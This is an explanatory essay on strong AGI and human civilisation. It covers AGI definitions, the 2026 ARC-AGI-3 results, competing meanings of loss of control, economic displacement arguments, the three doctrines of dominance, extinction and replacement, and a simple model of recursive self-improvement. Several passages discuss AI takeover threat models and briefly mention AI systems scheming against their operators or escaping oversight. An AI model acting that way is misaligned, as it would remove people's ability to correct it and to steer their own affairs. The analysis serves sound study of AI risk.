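# Strong artificial general intelligence and human civilisation: integration, control and loss of control

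## What do strong AGI, control and loss of control mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that would match people across the full range of mental work, whereas earlier programs matched them only at particular tasks such as chess. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have argued about what such machines would do to human civilisation. Some expect people to lose control of their own affairs. Others think that law and engineering can keep the machines under control, or that people will merge their minds with them. A few would accept a future in which machines are in charge. Much of the disagreement arises because these writers often use the same words in different senses.

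### Strong AGI, superintelligence and minds

A strong AGI is a machine that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do and can pursue plans without a person directing each step. The second ability matters as much as the first. A program that answered any question as well as an expert, but acted only when asked, would disrupt many professions, but people would still decide what happens next.

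Definitions of AGI differ. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, describe AGIs as systems that would perform at or above the human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. They contrast AGI with "narrow" AI, but admit that they draw a sharp line between the two only for simplicity. ARC Prize, a foundation that builds tests for AI systems, instead defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A machine that already had the skills of every profession but needed ten thousand tries to learn a new board game would meet much of the first definition but fail the second.

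Superintelligence goes a step further and refers to a machine that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that most accounts of it leave "intelligence" undefined. One exception they mention is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defines intelligence as the ability to hit small targets reliably in large search spaces. For example, almost none of the possible arrangements of a car's atoms would make a working car, but an engineer finds one that does. By this definition, a superintelligence would hit far smaller targets than any engineer could.

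Strong AGI need not lead to superintelligence. Bugaj and Goertzel, whose scenarios the survey reviews, describe a "capped intelligence" future in which something keeps every AGI at roughly human level. Other writers expect superintelligence to follow soon after strong AGI because of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their successors and progress accelerates. Even a capped AGI would differ importantly from a human worker because its owners could copy it cheaply.

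The word "strong" can cause confusion because it has an older use. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for the claim that a computer running the right program literally has a mind. He rejected the claim, arguing that a man who knows no Chinese could follow a rulebook well enough to answer written questions in Chinese without understanding them, and that a computer does nothing more than follow such rules. Even if Searle was right, a machine without understanding might still run a company or plan a war, so his argument doesn't rule out strong AGI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues take a similar view of goals in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). They say that a corporation can "want" higher returns for its shareholders without being conscious, and that an AI system can also count as having goals if it behaves in a sufficiently goal-directed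 way.

### Does any present system qualify?

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the event by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Bauschard (2026) points out in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?* that the company did not officially declare that it had built AGI. Much of the excitement was about ARC-AGI-3, a test made up of abstract, turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. ARC Prize tried the games on about 500 members of the public before release. People can solve all of them, and the human baseline is the median number of actions among those who finished a level.

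ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for Astra, obtained with different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. With the adapter and its highest effort setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. With reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 35.2% with the Standard harness and 96.7% with the adapter. This suggests that Astra's difficulty in the Standard test was more in keeping track of earlier moves than in working out the rules.

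It is debatable which score is more relevant to AGI. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness, and only that harness allows a fair comparison between companies. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concedes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored under the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% under that harness, which is still an enormous jump. The argument for using the higher score is that human players keep their memories between moves, and companies deploy a model together with its supporting software. The higher score is probably more informative about what AI could do to a civilisation.

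Neither score makes Astra a strong AGI. ARC Prize wrote, "We are not claiming that it is AGI", and its co-founder Mike Knoop added that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". When ARC Prize launched the test, it warned that a perfect score would not prove that a system was AGI. The test's games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which most of life lacks.

By late November other companies had caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It also lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so the newer figures should be compared with Astra's adapter score and do not measure progress from 62.7%.

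The best models now score so high on ARC-AGI-3 that it has little left to measure, and their shortcomings show up in ordinary work. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports users' complaints that GPT-6.2 Astra breaks off long tasks to ask strange questions and repeats steps in loops. The model scored 53 on an index of coding agents, the same as its predecessor. The complaints are second-hand and nobody has counted them, but they are consistent with *AI #197*, in which the newsletter writer thezvi found the model intelligent but a step back "on many forms of usefulness".

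OpenAI's own figures are less anecdotal. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that, on a test of analysts' work with real spreadsheets and reports, the model answered 62.5% of questions correctly on all five of five attempts. This measure is strict. If every question were equally hard and the attempts were independent, a model that was right 91% of the time would get about the same result, because 0.91 to the fifth power is roughly 0.62. Even then, about one answer in eleven would be wrong, so somebody would still need to check the work.

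On this evidence, no system of late 2026 clearly meets the definition of strong AGI. The best systems are close enough to the first half of the definition that whether they meet it depends on how much "nearly all" leaves out. The second half is harder to judge because none of these tests shows whether a system can carry out its own plan over weeks of work in the real world.

### Control over a machine, and control over one's affairs

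In discussions of AI risk, "loss of control" usually means loss of control over the AI. Somani and colleagues (2025), quoted by Chin and colleagues, describe situations where human oversight fails to "adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI". Others write of systems that operate outside human control, or that scheme against the people who run them. In each case, the AI is the thing to be controlled, and success means keeping it within bounds.

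Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable but not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. A goal is a desired state of the world, or a set of such states. This definition excludes travelling faster than light, which physics forbids; winning an honest lottery, which nobody can do reliably; and making the sun rise, which happens whatever anyone does.

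People can have control under either definition without having it under the other. For example, a hypothetical insurer replaces its claims staff with an AI system. The system follows every instruction and stops as soon as a manager switches it off, so the managers have full control by the usual definition. But the system is worse at the job than they expected. Claims pile up, and the people who knew how to settle them have gone. Chin and colleagues' list of ways AI reduces human control includes companies cutting their workforce on the false assumption that AI can replace it. They compare this to a farmer who brings in a great harvest but cannot cook and stays hungry.

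The Slammer worm, a self-copying program that spread across the internet in 2003, illustrates the reverse case. It reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, according to figures that Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, and nobody could recall it. If a hospital had kept its patient records on a separate network, its staff would have had no control over the worm but would have gone on treating patients as planned.

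Loss of control, in this wider sense, means that people can no longer set or achieve the goals that matter to them, whether or not an AI has gained that power. The narrower sense, failure to constrain a machine, still matters because it can lead to the wider loss. If a superintelligence pursued its own goals and nobody could stop it, people would very likely lose most of what they cared about. Chin and colleagues object that writers often assume this without explaining how the first failure leads to the second. They look for the explanation in four requirements that anyone in control has to meet, each of which AI can undermine without taking power for itself.

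The drawback of the wide definition is that it covers a great deal. Chin and colleagues accept that losing control, as they define it, has long been possible and doesn't require anything close to superintelligence. A court overwhelmed by AI-generated fake evidence has lost some control, and so has a species overthrown by its machines. To distinguish these cases, they ask who has lost control and at what level. The same system might give control to a company's owners while taking it from the employees, and a person can lose control over a small matter while keeping it over the large ones.

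Some writers also doubt that people can lose control of AI, because they say people never had it. Watson and Brezovec (2025) go further and argue that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never command it, and should try to work with its own logic. Chin and colleagues reply that this "attunement" relies on much the same methods as their own notion of control, such as watching how a system behaves and shaping the conditions around it. The reply seems fair, because a government that reliably lowers unemployment through taxes and incentives has control in the sense that matters here, even though it commands no employer to hire. Nyholm (2022) raises the moral worry that, while self-control is usually good, control over others can amount to slavery. This worry applies more to the narrow definition than to the wide one, because people might keep hold of their own goals without commanding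 the machines.

### Three responses and where they came from

People worried about losing control to machines before there were computers. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand, published a letter in a Christchurch newspaper titled *Darwin among the Machines*. He wrote that machines were evolving faster than animals or plants, and that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. Butler was a satirist, and it is hard to say how seriously he meant this, but his writings contain three responses that people still debate.

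One is acceptance, as the letter suggests that people might live quite comfortably as the machines' domestic animals. But it then calls for the destruction of every machine, the most drastic form of control, and in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) a country has done something close to this. A dissenting author in the novel regards machines as extra limbs of the human body. In his view, people and machines form one creature, so there is no rival to fear. This is an early form of integration, the joining of human minds to machines.

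In 1951 Alan Turing, a mathematician who helped found computer science, argued in the lecture *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* that thinking machines, once they existed, would soon outstrip human powers. He said people should expect the machines to take control at some stage, much as in *Erewhon*. In a radio talk the same year, he considered turning off the power at the right moments as a remedy, and said that even if this worked, people should feel greatly humbled as a species.

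Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposed safeguards for AGI and grouped them by where they act. Societal measures act on people and institutions, and include regulating AGI research, giving it up, merging with machines and doing nothing. External constraints limit what a finished AGI can do, for example by confining it to a sealed computer. Internal constraints shape the AGI itself, for example by building it only to answer questions or having it learn human values. They thought regulation, merging and confinement were among the most promising ideas for the medium term. For the long term, they favoured value learning and designs that resemble the human mind.

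Their categories do not match the three responses exactly. Integration is a single item on their list, "merging with machines". (They also discuss integrating AGIs with society, but by that they mean fitting machines into human laws and markets.) Most of the rest is control, from regulation to designing the machine's goals. Acceptance is the hardest to find, because their heading "do nothing" covers people with very different reasons. Some thought AGI too distant to bother with, an opinion that is much harder to defend after the 2026 scores. Some thought it would be harmless. Only those who saw the possible bad consequences and found them tolerable were accepting a runaway outcome, in which people can no longer steer or stop AI development or the AI systems themselves.

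In early December 2026, thezvi described a wave of discussion about what people would do with a superintelligence that shared their aims. He reported that many participants rejected "handoverism", the idea of handing the future to AI. Many also conceded that strong forces would push towards a handover anyway, and that every known alternative looks worse in one way or another.

Sotala and Yampolskiy argue that any proposal for avoiding catastrophe must include a way to ensure that most AGIs, or perhaps nearly all, are either safe by design or unable to do considerable harm. Even a perfect method for building one safe AGI would therefore leave open how to get other developers to use it.

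## Why would strong AGI disrupt civilisation more than earlier technologies did?

Earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, and people moved to work that machines could not yet do. When tractors replaced farm labourers, factories and offices could hire them or their children because those jobs still needed human judgement. A strong AGI could by definition do nearly all cognitive work, including the work that needs judgement and most of the new jobs its arrival created, so displaced workers would have few other jobs to move to. Writers disagree about whether people would lose little more than their wages or would also lose their place on Earth.

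### People as a vestigial class

Wolf Tivy (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Possible and Deadly*, takes the darker view. Tivy, an editor at Palladium Magazine, does not rely on a sudden breakthrough or a surprise attack, and he says that events could unfold slowly or quickly with the same result. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People hold their position because they are better than anything else at organised general intelligence.
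2. AGI could run industry, and defend it, without people.
3. A class with no decisive capability of its own eventually loses its privileges.
4. AGI would therefore displace people.

Tivy supports the claim about intelligence by comparing people, who have mastered farming, metallurgy and war, with beavers and ants, which each master one way of life. This seems right as far as it goes, but intelligence also has to be organised to give people this much power. An engineer alone on an island has the same brain as an engineer in a chip factory but far less power. A machine with a better brain would not automatically gain the institutions and tools that make human brains powerful. Tivy answers that people would hand these over because companies could make money by putting AGI to work inside them.

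The claim about industry is demanding because an industry that maintains itself has to produce its own chips, power and spare parts. If even one essential step still needed people, they could stop production by refusing to work, so machines that could do 95% of the work would not be enough. Tivy thinks the claim needs "only modest extrapolations" of present industrial technology. He imagines cheap robots operating the equipment that factories already have, and a mixed workforce of people and machines designing better robots until no task needs a person.

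If machines did become able to sustain industry without people, they could be dangerous without being hostile. Tivy points out that an automated industry needs controlled conditions only inside its factories. Polluted air and poisoned farmland would harm people without disrupting production.

### Do groups without power keep their rights?

Tivy's conclusion depends most on his claim that vestigial classes "always get phased out over time". His example is the bureaucracies that mobilised whole populations for the world wars and then became the new regimes, whichever side had won. This shows that those who do the decisive work tend to gain power, but it is weaker evidence of what happens to everyone else.

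Japan's samurai are a better test. They kept their hereditary stipends through more than two centuries of peace. In 1873 the Meiji government began conscripting commoners into its army, and by the end of 1876 it had converted the stipends into government bonds and forbidden most samurai to wear swords. Some rebelled the next year, and the conscripts defeated them. Tivy's rule holds here, although it took a long time to take effect. But the other former samurai kept their lives and the ordinary protection of the law, and many found good posts in the new state because they still had useful skills, which people might not have in a world with strong AGI.

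Small children and people with severe disabilities can neither work nor fight, yet the law in most countries protects them. Many countries also have laws against cruelty to animals, so "always" is too strong. But this protection comes from people with power who care about those without it, and it can fail when they stop caring. Nazi Germany gassed about 70,000 disabled people in 1940 and 1941, partly on the grounds that they used up resources in wartime. This fits Tivy's remark that a serious war creates immense pressure to get rid of whatever is not contributing. Public protest led Hitler to halt the central programme, but the killing continued less openly.

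People can also keep a legal right after losing what it protects. An 1868 treaty guaranteed the Black Hills to the Sioux, and Congress took the land nine years later, after prospectors had found gold there. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux. They have refused the money and still want the land.

It would be more defensible to say that a group without power keeps its rights as long as somebody with power wants it to. Under strong AGI, either the people who command the machines or the machines themselves would hold that power. Tivy considers both possibilities and doesn't trust either group. Rulers who depended on AGI to keep other AGI in check would be like a prince who relies on mercenaries. Egypt's sultans relied on slave soldiers, the Mamluks, who killed the sultan in 1250 and took power.

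If human welfare depended on the machines' goodwill instead, engineers would have to give the machines the right goals. Engineers normally solve such problems by trial and error, which requires being able to switch off a failed system and start again. Tivy doubts they could do this with a system cleverer than they are. He may be wrong, but the question can't be settled from history, because no vestigial class has ever had the chance to design its successors.

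### What would people earn?

Even if people kept all their rights, most would still need an income. The economist David Ricardo gave a reason for optimism in 1817, when he showed that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. They can gain if they differ in how much of one good they must give up to make another. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 100 reports or answer 100 letters, while a person can write one report or answer ten letters. Each letter answered means one fewer report from the machine but only a tenth of a report fewer from the person, so the person has a comparative advantage in letters. Both sides can gain if the person answers letters and the machine writes reports.

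In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss a common comparison in which people are to a superintelligence as ants are to people. A superintelligence might still find it worthwhile to trade with much weaker creatures, because it would have better uses for its own time.

But the gain from trade can be tiny. If the machine in the example rents for 2 dollars an hour, it can answer ten letters for 20 cents, so nobody would pay a person more than 20 cents for an hour of answering letters. At that wage, the person is better off than without any trade but earns too little to live on.

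In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) works out this limit for a whole economy. He assumes that computers will eventually be able to do all economically valuable work, each kind with a finite amount of computing, and that the supply of computing will keep growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and arts and crafts are probably supplementary.

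He shows that computers would end up doing all the bottleneck work, though people might do some of it alongside them. If only people did an essential task, the amount done would stay fixed while everything else expanded, and the task would hold back the whole economy. It would then be worthwhile to put computers on that task too, so Ricardo's principle would not reserve any essential tasks for people.

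Pay would have a ceiling:

wage ≤ *A* × *C*

Here *C* is the computing needed to replicate the most demanding work that a person with a given skill can do, and *A* is the extra output the economy gets from one more unit of computing. Suppose an hour of someone's work takes 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations to replicate, and a machine that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second rents for 2 dollars an hour. The machine would take 3,600 seconds, or one hour, to do the same work, so an employer has no reason to pay the person much more than 2 dollars. If better software halved the number of operations, this limit on the person's hourly pay would fall to 1 dollar.

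Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument as a prediction that most human work won't be automated because it isn't important enough. Restrepo is more cautious and calls this an "intriguing possibility" for much of today's work. It would also be less comforting than it sounds, because restaurants would replace waiters if their wages rose above the cost of the computing that could do their jobs. In his model, people keep such work because there are already enough of them to make their labour cheap.

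Restrepo nevertheless concludes that workers as a group would earn more than they did before AGI. He imagines a small, representative group of them moving to a zone without AGI and producing things in the old way. He assumes that doubling all inputs doubles output, so the group would earn the old wages there. He also assumes a competitive economy that already makes the best use of everyone, so the move could not raise total output. The workers must therefore produce, and earn, at least as much in the AGI economy as they would in the zone.

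This result is about what wages can buy. If the average worker could earn no more than 2 dollars an hour, either prices would have to fall until 2 dollars bought at least as much as an hour's pay does now, or demand for computing would have to push the machine's rent well above 2 dollars.

The proof also assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. A farm in the AGI-free zone needs land, and the owner of a data centre might outbid the farmer for it. Restrepo accepts that his reasoning fails in this case, but replies that AGI would help to expand the supply of land and energy, and that the combined income from wages and such resources would still rise. This is less reassuring for people who rent land than for people who own it, because renters would not receive the income from it.

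Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, are much less certain than Restrepo that workers would benefit. They note that he compares full automation with none, whereas workers would be starting from today's partial automation. In the past, wages have fallen when machines took over the most expert parts of a job. They also worry that the shareholders of AGI companies might gain so much political power that workers would no longer be paid what their work was worth. If that happened, even the 2-dollar ceiling would be too high, because it depends on employers having to compete for staff.

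Some work seems to need a human being, such as professional sport, where spectators care about human struggle. Thompson and colleagues also show that such work need not stop AGI from taking over the rest of the economy, because output could grow without limit as long as computers could do *enough* of the tasks. Athletes might keep their jobs, but they would have little power to hold up production.

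Even if wages did rise, labour's share of total income would shrink towards zero in Restrepo's model, because computing power keeps growing and the value of human work does not. This is probably the clearest difference from earlier technologies. Power looms ruined many weavers, but mill owners still needed workers, who could strike for better pay. Restrepo writes that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world, whereas today the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working.

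### How quickly could it happen?

Restrepo's results describe the end of a process that could take a long time. He puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second, based on a 2023 estimate, and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On these figures, all the world's computers would have matched 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Both estimates are rough, and computing capacity has grown since 2023, but they suggest that the software for strong AGI could exist for years before there is enough hardware to replace most workers.

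Restrepo expects a gradual transition when computing is scarce. Computers first take the tasks that need the least computing, and workers shift to harder ones. When computing is plentiful and progress depends on better software, each advance can automate a task immediately. Workers who do what the software still cannot may earn large premiums for a while, until an advance automates the last of their tasks and their pay drops suddenly.

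Thompson and colleagues think scarcity could last. They cite a slowdown in microprocessor improvement, from 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 to 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which estimated that employing people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. In October 2025 they argued that some abilities might need enormous amounts of computing, because the best AI scored 16% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-2 while people averaged 62%. That evidence now looks weaker, because less than a year later GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the successor test, ARC-AGI-3, even with the Standard harness.

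The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even cheap and capable AI would change society slowly. They made the case in a 2025 essay and answered critics later that year in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They use "normal" to mean that AI's benefits and harms arise when people use it, and that a long chain of events separates a new capability from a changed society. The word does not mean trivial, since they compare AI to electricity.

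Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* describes a chain in which researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people choose to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Later steps depend on earlier ones, and real-world use feeds back into research. In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, superintelligence instead emerges inside a laboratory in relative isolation. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference, describes speed limits at every stage and effects that unfold over decades.

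In an article on the publisher O'Reilly's website, Narayanan gives factory electrification as one example. Owners who just replaced a steam engine with a large electric motor gained little. The big gains came decades later, when owners redesigned their buildings and workflows around many small motors. Some institutions hardly adapt at all. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite its obvious drawbacks.

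They also dispute that people have taken up AI unusually fast, because having access to a tool doesn't mean using it. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users tried them on any given day. A survey by the American Medical Association found that most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. Only 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year earlier.

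These numbers predate the much stronger models of 2026, so they provide little evidence of how quickly people are adopting those models. The ChatGPT figure can even support the opposing view. Narayanan and Kapoor add that use of thinking models rose dramatically when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, so one product change removed a barrier that had lasted almost a year. Their argument is strongest for barriers that a software update is unlikely to remove, such as medical liability law.

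They said in advance that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more sceptical of their view, so the test scores of 2026 do not refute it. Evidence from workplaces would be more relevant, but a rise in the number of firms that use AI would mean little unless those firms also produced more of value. For instance, both sides in a lawsuit might use AI to write longer briefs, which would benefit only the winner.

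Employment among young workers may be an earlier signal. If beginners mostly do the tasks that take the least computing to automate, Restrepo's gradual transition would affect them before their senior colleagues. But a recession can also stop firms hiring beginners, so it would be useful to compare young people in jobs that AI can do with those in jobs that it cannot.

Unreliable AI gives firms another reason to wait, because a firm that needs a person to check each answer has not replaced that person. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) describes a paper in which Kapoor, Narayanan and others propose that developers measure the reliability of AI agents separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. OpenAI's five-attempt test of GPT-6.2 Astra on analysts' work is one such measure. Unreliability is a technical obstacle, however, and better models could remove it.

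### Can slow change be radical?

Tivy says that speed makes no difference to the outcome, so slow adoption does not answer his argument. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique by oliviahelens, likewise objects that a change can be gradual and still different in kind from earlier ones. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* goes further. It interprets Narayanan as expecting a continuous path, over a few decades, to systems that could substitute for people in much of what they do, and concludes that "normal" is the wrong word for this.

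Narayanan and Kapoor's answer to Tivy concerns control, and they say one could accept their economic argument but reject this one. They think people can keep advanced AI under control without first giving it the right goals, and that this does not seem particularly hard. Many limits on an AI system lie outside it. For example, a hospital decides whether software may prescribe drugs, and the software cannot change that by becoming cleverer. Tivy would reply that hospitals and armies will lift such limits themselves when their rivals do. People could then lose control gradually, without any AI seizing it.

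Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the idea that biology fixes human ability. They argue that people are powerful because they master tools, and that AI is one of those tools. This is their best reply to Tivy's claim about intelligence, since a team of people with AI may keep pace with AI alone. But the reply works only while the people add something. In chess, teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone, but today a human partner adds little. Narayanan and Kapoor think few real tasks are like chess in this way.

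They don't claim to know what will follow the more advanced but still manageable AI they describe. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

### Which premise divides the camps?

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' published statements into three camps. Two of the paper's four authors work at ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligence, but the classification is useful even to readers who don't share that group's aims.

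Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the first state or company with superintelligence to overpower all others. AI would speed up AI research, so a small lead would keep growing. The leader could then use its advantage to build weapons, such as missile defences good enough to make a rival's nuclear arsenal useless. Supporters of the extinction doctrine expect people to lose control of superintelligence and then, most probably, die out. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many or most human tasks while states and markets survive. Tivy uses "replacement" differently, to mean the end of human beings.

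The dominance and extinction camps largely agree about how fast AI will progress and how powerful it will become. They disagree about whether a superintelligence's operators could keep it under control. The replacement camp mostly expects slower progress, but Amadori and colleagues also place in it essays by Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, who both expected dramatic advances within a few years. The camp's members share a belief that the basic political and economic order would survive.

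Individuals are harder to sort into the three camps. Amodei has also put the chance of something going "quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation at between 10% and 25%, and argued that democracies must stay ahead of China in AI, so he could belong to any of the three depending on which text one reads.

Tivy belongs with the extinction camp and Restrepo's model fits the replacement camp, but both accept that machines could do all the essential work. They disagree about whether law and property can last once people are no longer useful. In Restrepo's model, people go on collecting wages and rents in a working market. Tivy sees ownership as one of the roles left over when people no longer do anything productive, and thinks it will last only while something more than custom enforces it.

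Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, whose work Amadori and colleagues summarise, compare the danger to the "resource curse". Rulers who live off oil have less need of an educated, productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools or freedoms. Rulers who lived off AI could neglect their citizens for the same reason. Norway, the usual counterexample, has remained a prosperous democracy since it found oil in 1969. But it was already a democracy, and its government still needed Norwegians to staff the ministries, the police and the army. A government with strong AGI might not need its citizens even for those jobs.

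## Could AI improve itself faster than people can respond?

Self-improving AI, the exception that Narayanan and Kapoor allow, is an old idea. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He added that people would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

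In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued that people might not keep up with machines that could try out ideas faster than humans. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can adapt thousands of times faster by trying out ideas in their heads. The gap between such machines and people would be similar. Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. The thirty years ended in 2023, though he also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

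Good assumed that each machine's greater ability would outweigh the greater difficulty of the next improvement. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out that an explosion need not follow if ideas become harder to find or if research runs short of something other than intelligence. Disagreement about these limits is much of the reason some people expect a fast takeoff, in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence in months or even days, while others expect a slow one lasting years or decades. Even a slow takeoff can be quick by ordinary standards. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano defined it as one in which world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. At recent growth rates, doubling takes more than twenty years.

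### A simple model

Let *r* be the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Cumulative effort means all the research done so far, so doubling it takes as much new work as all past work combined. Software quality can mean how little computing an AI needs to reach a given level of ability.

To double software quality once more, cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that software twice as good does twice as much research in a month. Each stage then needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the one before, but the work goes twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

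2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the previous one. If *r* is exactly 1, the doublings come at a steady pace.

The speed of improvement depends heavily on *r*. If *r* = 1.5, for example, each doubling takes 0.79 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the second takes 4.8 months, the third 3.8 months and the tenth about three weeks. Even an endless series of such doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 29 months. No real system could improve forever, because solving a problem always takes some minimum amount of computation, but software could improve a thousandfold before reaching such a limit.

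If *r* = 0.7, each doubling takes 1.35 times as long as the last. The first five doublings, a 32-fold improvement, would take only about five years, but all ten would take about 27.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" only for the case where ability would become infinite in finite time. They call the less extreme case "self-sustaining acceleration", where progress keeps speeding up even if nobody adds more researchers or computers.

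### Computing, experiments and data

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI this takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with most of the rest going to experiments. If AI produced ideas a hundred times faster but had the same number of chips to test them on, most would have to wait.

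Suppose that doubling software quality multiplies the research done each month by 2^*a*, where *a* is less than 1 if experiments hold the work back. Each doubling then takes 2^(1/*r* − *a*) times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if *r* × *a* is greater than 1. With *r* = 1.5 and *a* = 0.5, each doubling takes 1.12 times as long, so a shortage of experiments would turn the explosive case into a slowdown.

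Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition of the same form and try to quantify it. They take *r* to be about 1, because algorithms became about three times as efficient each year while research effort also roughly tripled. But they list estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 1.5 times a year for small models to 10 times a year for the whole process of building a model. If research effort triples every year, these figures imply an *r* between 0.4 and 2.1, a range that includes both of the illustrative cases. Eth and Davidson (2025) conclude in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates the research, which is consistent with these figures but does not follow from them.

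To estimate the other half of the condition, Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into a single score. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which is too little to sustain acceleration. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain. In the simple model, *a* would be about 0.56, and with *r* = 1 each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last.

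Cunningham and colleagues stress that the calculation is rough. They think the fourfold figure is probably too high, and a lower figure would make the loop even weaker. But they also expect each point to become more valuable as models improve.

Even a loop that passed the threshold might stay above it only for a while. Suppose training a model involves two steps that each cost 50 million dollars. If AI makes one step a hundred times cheaper, the total falls from 100 million to 50.5 million, and further work on that step can save at most another 0.5 million. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the low ones.

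AI models have been tested on NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster, and that a further gain of 1% took a person roughly 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that failed. Six AI models, starting from a highly optimised version, made only small contributions. Those models are now several months old, but the test did measure improvement in training and not just the amount of code written.

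A lack of data could also limit the loop. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that most skills take practice, and that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise. For example, an automated researcher could check within minutes whether a new algorithm ran faster, but it might take years to learn whether a peace agreement would last. Simulations would help only if the researcher already knew what success looked like. AI might therefore become superhuman at AI research well before it became superhuman at diplomacy.

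Better AI earns more revenue, which can ease some of these limits by paying for more chips and data, although data centres take longer to build than software. A company whose AI became superhuman only at programming and mathematics could still be very dangerous, so the argument from data is stronger against a sudden general superintelligence than against a sudden crisis.

### Is AI research already speeding up?

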